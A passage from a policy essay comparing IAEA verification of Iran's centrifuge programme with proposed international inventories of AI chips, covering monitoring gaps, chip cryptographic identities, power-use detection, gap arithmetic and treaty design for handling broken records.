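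Even if both bills became law, the result would fall well short of an inventory. The Chip Security Act would cover chips that companies export from the United States and some later transfers abroad, but not chips that stay in the country or those that China makes for itself. The information would go to the American government, and other countries would have no way to check it.

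## Where the Iranian case carries over to AI chips, and where it does not

AI-governance researchers often treat nuclear inspection as a model for inspecting AI, but they mostly draw general lessons about treaties and inspectors and have said little about the lost centrifuge count. The closer comparison of rotor tubes with chips, including the arithmetic about gaps, is an inference from the Iranian record, not an argument these researchers make.

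### What researchers have drawn from nuclear inspection

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed about fifty years of nuclear inspections and was cautiously optimistic. For each of the three main types of nuclear treaty, the strongest inspection system had no known major failure. Weaker early systems had several, and missed secret plants in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Baker thought AI inspections could be about as manageable as nuclear ones if governments first developed ways to check chips without exposing the owner's secrets and set up a limited inspection system that they could expand quickly once they had the political will.

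In Baker's study, the IAEA's good record is for monitoring nuclear material. The JCPOA added monitoring of Iran's centrifuge workshops, which Baker describes in a footnote as the agency's usual safeguards extended to new kinds of site. The cameras were ordinary, but they had no basis in the safeguards agreement. A chip inventory would count manufactured objects, so it would be more like monitoring the workshops than the uranium stores.

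Thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, 2026). Each government had a reason to keep admitting the other's inspectors, because it wanted its own to stay. Iran had no inspectors abroad, so it lacked this incentive. The United States and China could give it to each other in an AI agreement, but smaller countries that joined under pressure might be in Iran's position.

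Andersson Sundén and his co-authors also compared inspection rules across 33 treaties. International inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as governments that inspected each other directly. They recommend the same approach for AI, relying first on continuous monitoring, with on-site inspections as a backup. Inspectors had continuous monitoring in Iran's workshops, but no separate right to enter and count rotor tubes when the cameras stopped. An AI treaty would need a right of inspection that still applies if the cameras stop.

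Other authors cite Iran as either a success or a warning. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites the IAEA's exposure of Iran's secret enrichment plants in the early 2000s as evidence that layered monitoring catches violations. Baker gives the IAEA less credit because it began investigating the first two sites after tips from intelligence agencies. An AI inspectorate would probably need such tips too.

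In *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, Wasil (2024) argues, based on the American withdrawal from the JCPOA in 2018, that it is unrealistic to expect any country's compliance to stay constant. He therefore thinks an AI agreement should aim to buy time for safety research rather than last forever. Brundage wrote *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* during the bombing of Iran in June 2025. He supports an IAEA for AI, but points out that war broke out even though hardly anyone doubted the real IAEA's main conclusions about Iran.

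*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) similarly complains that inspectors can identify violations decades before the violator faces any consequences. It also contrasts nuclear inspectors, who can count centrifuges, with people who test AI models and can never prove that a dangerous ability is absent. This contrast overstates what nuclear inspectors can do, because they could count the centrifuges that Iran showed them but couldn't prove that there were no others.

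### What carries over

An unused chip is about as easy to hide as an unused rotor tube. Baker notes that enrichment scatters particles that inspectors can detect, and sees no obvious equivalent for AI. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that chips aren't radioactive, so border detectors won't find them. In describing how nuclear and AI inspections differ, both compare chips with uranium. Unused rotor tubes aren't radioactive and don't scatter particles either, so the Iranian workshops are a better guide than the uranium stores to what a chip inspector would face.

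Chips are harder to follow than Iran's rotor tubes in that they pass through dealers, server makers and cloud companies in many countries, whereas the tubes went from a few workshops to one government's enrichment programme.

Monitoring inside a country would depend on its government's consent, as it did in Iran. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, assessed 24 of the IAEA's tools and rated the feasibility of compulsory hardware inventories as low for now, because no international body has the power to demand them.

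The usual way to deal with a gap in one record is to keep several. Krawec recommends overlapping sources of information. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers: security features in the chips, devices that tap the network between them, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each could in principle verify compliance without the others.

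These layers are technically independent, but less so politically. In June 2022 Iran ended the use of 27 cameras and two measuring instruments with one short letter. A government that wanted to end chip monitoring could disconnect the network taps and sensors, stop its chips from responding to inspectors' queries, and cancel the interviews, all on the same day. Foreign intelligence gathering would continue, and a few whistleblowers might still come forward.

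An outsider's attack could also destroy the record, as at Karaj. If a missile hit a data centre with 10,000 chips, the owner could claim that all of them had burned and secretly keep 3,000. The attack might come from a party to the agreement, since Scher and colleagues provide for disrupting dangerous AI projects if necessary. Schiff (2026), in *Reconstructing Iran's Nuclear Baseline*, thinks the strikes on Iran probably damaged some records. Key scientists are also dead, and without their knowledge even a fully cooperative Iranian government might be unable to give a complete account.

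Finally, the host can withhold any data that stays on site. Baker lists cameras that don't transmit live pictures among the precautions that protect secrets during nuclear inspections. AI companies guard their secrets at least as closely, so they would probably ask for the same precaution. Unless negotiators plan otherwise, a chip agreement could easily end up with recordings in sealed boxes on the host's territory, the arrangement that failed in Iran.

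### Why a foreign factory record matters

Iran made its own centrifuge rotors, but most countries buy their AI chips from factories abroad, as Iraq bought its Scud missiles. If inspectors could count chips at those factories, then after a government expelled them they would still know how many chips existed and how many the country had legally imported, though not how many it had smuggled in.

This is probably the most important difference between the two cases. It also helps after an attack, because inspectors would know the maximum number of chips that could have survived.

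Brundage thinks chips are much easier to monitor than nuclear supply chains, since there is only one TSMC and one ASML. But a country that makes its own chips is in much the same position as Iran. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia uses its own Ascend chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The data centre has only about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, so this is a small problem so far. Ansari estimates that the concentration of chip-making could stop giving governments enough leverage sometime between about 2032 and 2036. The more ambitious monitoring features he wants in chips could take six to eight years or more to develop and deploy, which leaves very little time to spare.

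### Two kinds of gap

Chips can also carry cryptographic identities, which would make some gaps in monitoring much easier to repair. Suppose the cameras fail for a month at a data centre with 10,000 registered chips. When inspectors return, they have every chip sign a random number, and 9,950 return valid signatures. The inspectors then know that 50 chips are missing or broken, and which ones. Similarly, inspectors who find a broken seal on a storeroom of numbered rotor tubes can check which tubes are missing.

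A month without cameras at a chip factory is more like Karaj, because the factory may have made chips that nobody registered, leaving inspectors with no list of them to check. If a chip agreement can provide robust monitoring in only a few places, those should be the factories and packaging plants.

The identities are only as secure as the keys inside the chips. Ansari thinks a well-equipped government laboratory could break into individual chips, but that breaking into thousands would be implausibly expensive. He worries more about a secret weakness added during design or manufacturing, which would affect a whole production run. He argues that chips don't need to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find later. The Iranian case shows the limits of that standard, because the IAEA's seals and camera housings met it and the agency still lost the record.

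Even a perfect recount would show only that the chips were still there. It would not show what they had done while nobody was watching. A cluster of 10,000 H100s working in good conditions for four weeks could perform:

*10,000 × 10¹⁵ operations a second × 2.4 million seconds = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations*

That is slightly more than it took to train GPT-4. In June 2022 the IAEA thought it might be able to tolerate a gap of three to four weeks in the centrifuge record. Under a chip agreement, the owner could use a four-week gap to train a banned model, copy it elsewhere and then present every chip for inspection.

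Inspectors would therefore have less time to catch a violation than they had with Iran. The JCPOA's limits were meant to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes to an AI system might take only hours or minutes, although he says the most dangerous activities could take months. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that inspectors who discover a banned training run after the owner has copied the model have provided "information, not a warning".

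### What electricity can reveal

Inspectors could also look for unregistered clusters by monitoring power use. Ansari considers this method ready for coarse detection, but it can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. He found no published study that measured how often it raises false alarms.

Outside researchers can already find many of the biggest sites without any right to inspect them. By September 2026, Epoch AI's public database covered 86 of these sites, which held an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power. More than half of the total had still not been publicly located.

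A hidden chip becomes easier to detect when someone switches it on, much as a hidden centrifuge does when someone feeds uranium into it. Chips stored in a warehouse use no power, and their owner could also divide them between many small sites. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on computers spread across continents. Those models are small by current standards, and it is unclear whether the method would work for the largest ones.

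### How much a gap could hide

The IAEA at least started with a verified baseline in Iran, whereas companies have already sold millions of AI chips without one. The growth rate of sales determines how much the missing baseline matters and how much a later gap in monitoring would matter.

Suppose the computing power sold each quarter had always doubled every nine months, the recent rate that Epoch AI found, and no chip had ever stopped working. The total sold to date would then also double every nine months. The total *g* months ago was 2^(−g/9) of what it is today, and everything else was sold since then:

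*share sold in the last g months = 1 − 2^(−g/9)*

Five months ago, for example, the total was 68 per cent of today's, so chips sold since then make up the other 32 per cent. If inspectors had been unable to monitor any factory during that time, their records could be missing up to 32 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

That share shrinks once monitoring resumes. The total doubles twice in 18 months, while the number of chips sold during the gap stays the same, so their share falls to a quarter of what it was, or about 8 per cent. The table applies the formula to gaps of different lengths.

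| Length of gap | Largest possible share when the gap ends | 18 months later | 36 months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month, like the missing Karaj recording | 7% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 5 months | 32% | 8% | 2% |
| 11 months, like the Esfahan workshops | 57% | 14% | 4% |
| 36 months, like most of Iran's workshops | 94% | 23% | 6% |

These figures are upper limits, because they assume that all the factories went unmonitored and that inspectors never found any of the chips sold during the gap. Most buyers would use their chips openly, and inspectors could add them to the register afterwards. If the gap affected only the supply to one country that bought a tenth of the world's chips, the upper limit after five months would be about 3 per cent.

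Assuming that chips never retire makes little difference. If every chip stopped working after four years, the share of the total covered by a five-month gap would rise only from 32 to 33 per cent, because so little of the total is that old. The growth rate matters more. If sales doubled every 18 months instead of every nine, the gap would cover about 18 per cent of the total, but that share would shrink more slowly. Eighteen months later it would still be about 9 per cent, slightly more than with the faster growth.

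Even a small percentage error in a count can amount to a lot of chips. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Together they had as much computing power as 2 million H100s. An error of 0.05 per cent in that one company's count for one quarter would equal 1,000 H100s, enough to reach the draft treaty's training limit in 12 days.

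Old gaps in the count shrink only relative to the total stock of chips, which helps little if the limit on training is fixed. Chips may also last longer than the usual few years if they are stored unused or run only occasionally.

Gaps in a centrifuge count probably lose importance more slowly than gaps in a chip count. Iran's oldest model, the IR-1, was still its most numerous decades after the design appeared. A gap can also become more important. A war that destroyed declared data centres would raise the share of the remaining chips that might be hidden, as the June 2025 strikes did for Iran's centrifuges.

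The formula also applies to chips sold before any baseline existed, which are like one very long gap. If inspectors began to monitor every factory today, those older chips would fall to a quarter of the world's total after 18 months and about 6 per cent after three years. Governments could make the inventory problem much smaller by starting to count at the factories now, even if they took years to agree on what to do with the count. Baker recommended a limited first system of this kind.

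### Planning for a broken record

If the Karaj cameras had sent each day's pictures to a vault outside Iran, the IAEA would have lost perhaps a day of footage from the missing camera in the attack, instead of about a month. A chip agreement could require such copies from the start. To protect the host, it could also require that the copies be encrypted and the key split, so that neither the host nor the inspectors could view the pictures alone.

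The main objection, which Daley identifies, is that a government can't take the copy back, so it has to consider what a rival could learn from the data with today's tools and with much better future ones. The copy would survive a bombing, but splitting the key would let the host block access by withholding its part, so the other half of the Iranian problem would remain. A cheaper option is to keep only a digital fingerprint of each recording abroad. This reveals almost nothing and would later show whether anyone had altered the recording, but it couldn't replace a recording that was destroyed. Full copies make most sense for factories, where the pictures would show how many chips were made but not what anyone was training.

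Live status signals would be less intrusive than live pictures. Each camera could send a short message every hour to confirm that it was recording, its view was clear and its housing was closed. Inspectors would then learn of a failure within an hour or two, rather than up to three months later as in Iran.

Daley warns that even such dull messages may show, through patterns of outages, how reliable a country's computing base is. Iran suspected that the Karaj cameras had helped the attackers, although they weren't connected to anything, and a network link would have made that suspicion much harder to dismiss. It would also be hard to tell from a lost signal alone whether the cause was a power cut, a broken cable or a government that wanted to go unmonitored for an hour.

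The parties would need to agree in advance on what happens when a monitoring signal stops. After the Karaj attack, inspectors waited more than ten weeks to see the cameras and six months to replace them, and had to negotiate each step. A chip agreement could require the host to report a failure within a day and admit inspectors within three. It could also require the chips to stay switched off and sealed until new cameras were running. Inspectors successfully used a similar arrangement when Iran moved the Karaj machines to Natanz under seal. If the gap lasted longer, the host would have to declare what had happened before anyone opened the surviving recordings.

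Deadlines need consequences for missing them. Daley suggests that the parties agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and on graduated responses, such as extra inspections or the suspension of market access. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could make refusal to cooperate a violation in itself, so nobody would have to prove what the host did during the gap. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want unusual computing activity to trigger some inspections automatically, because governments have tended not to demand special inspections of countries with a powerful protector.

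Shutting down a commercial data centre because of a faulty camera would be expensive, and owners would lobby hard for exceptions. More seriously, someone has to enforce a timetable, and Iran let the IAEA's timetable run out in 2022. The draft chip treaty would let the United States and China each veto the technical body's decisions, so a deadline might have the least effect on the two most important countries. It would at least make a refusal to comply obvious within days, when only a small stock of chips could have been hidden.

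A chip agreement would need separate rules for attacks by outsiders. At Karaj, Iranian staff cleared the workshop before inspectors saw it. An agreement could require the host to leave the monitoring equipment where it fell until inspectors arrived or, if that was too dangerous, to film the clearance and keep all the debris. The parties could also promise not to attack monitored sites. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten treaty clauses in which governments promised not to interfere with each other's satellites and similar means of monitoring, all in treaties between two countries. A chip agreement would need a broader promise among many countries.

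That promise wouldn't bind a country outside the agreement, and Israel was never a party to the JCPOA. The host may also have a good reason to move its surviving chips and keep their new location secret. There is a precedent for allowing this. Baker describes how START I, a nuclear arms treaty between Washington and Moscow, let either side suspend inspections while it dispersed its nuclear forces in a crisis. But a government could abuse such a clause, and inspections would stop just when everyone was most suspicious. The chips might partly fill this gap by continuing to sign inspectors' random numbers through a relay that hid their location. Inspectors would then know that the chips still existed, provided nobody had copied the keys, but not what they were being used for.

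Governments could also accept that the count will never be exact and set their limits accordingly:

*limit on declared chips = most chips a rival could safely have − largest possible hidden stock*

Suppose two governments could each tolerate the other having computing power equal to 1 million H100s. If inspectors might have missed up to 80,000, the limit on declared chips would be 920,000. If a gap in a factory's records then raised the possible hidden stock to 300,000, the limit would fall to 700,000 until inspectors had narrowed the range, which would give the host government a strong reason to help them.

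A country would also face the penalty when it had done nothing wrong. If an outsider bombed the cameras, the country would have to switch off chips, which could give its enemies a reason to attack. The parties might also never agree on the numbers. Daley recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Both figures were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, rather than findings from seismology, and the treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests.

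A margin for error suits an agreement that aims to keep two rivals roughly level, but it is of little use for the strictest proposals. If 1,000 unmonitored H100s are enough to break the rules, governments can't allow for an uncertainty of 80,000.
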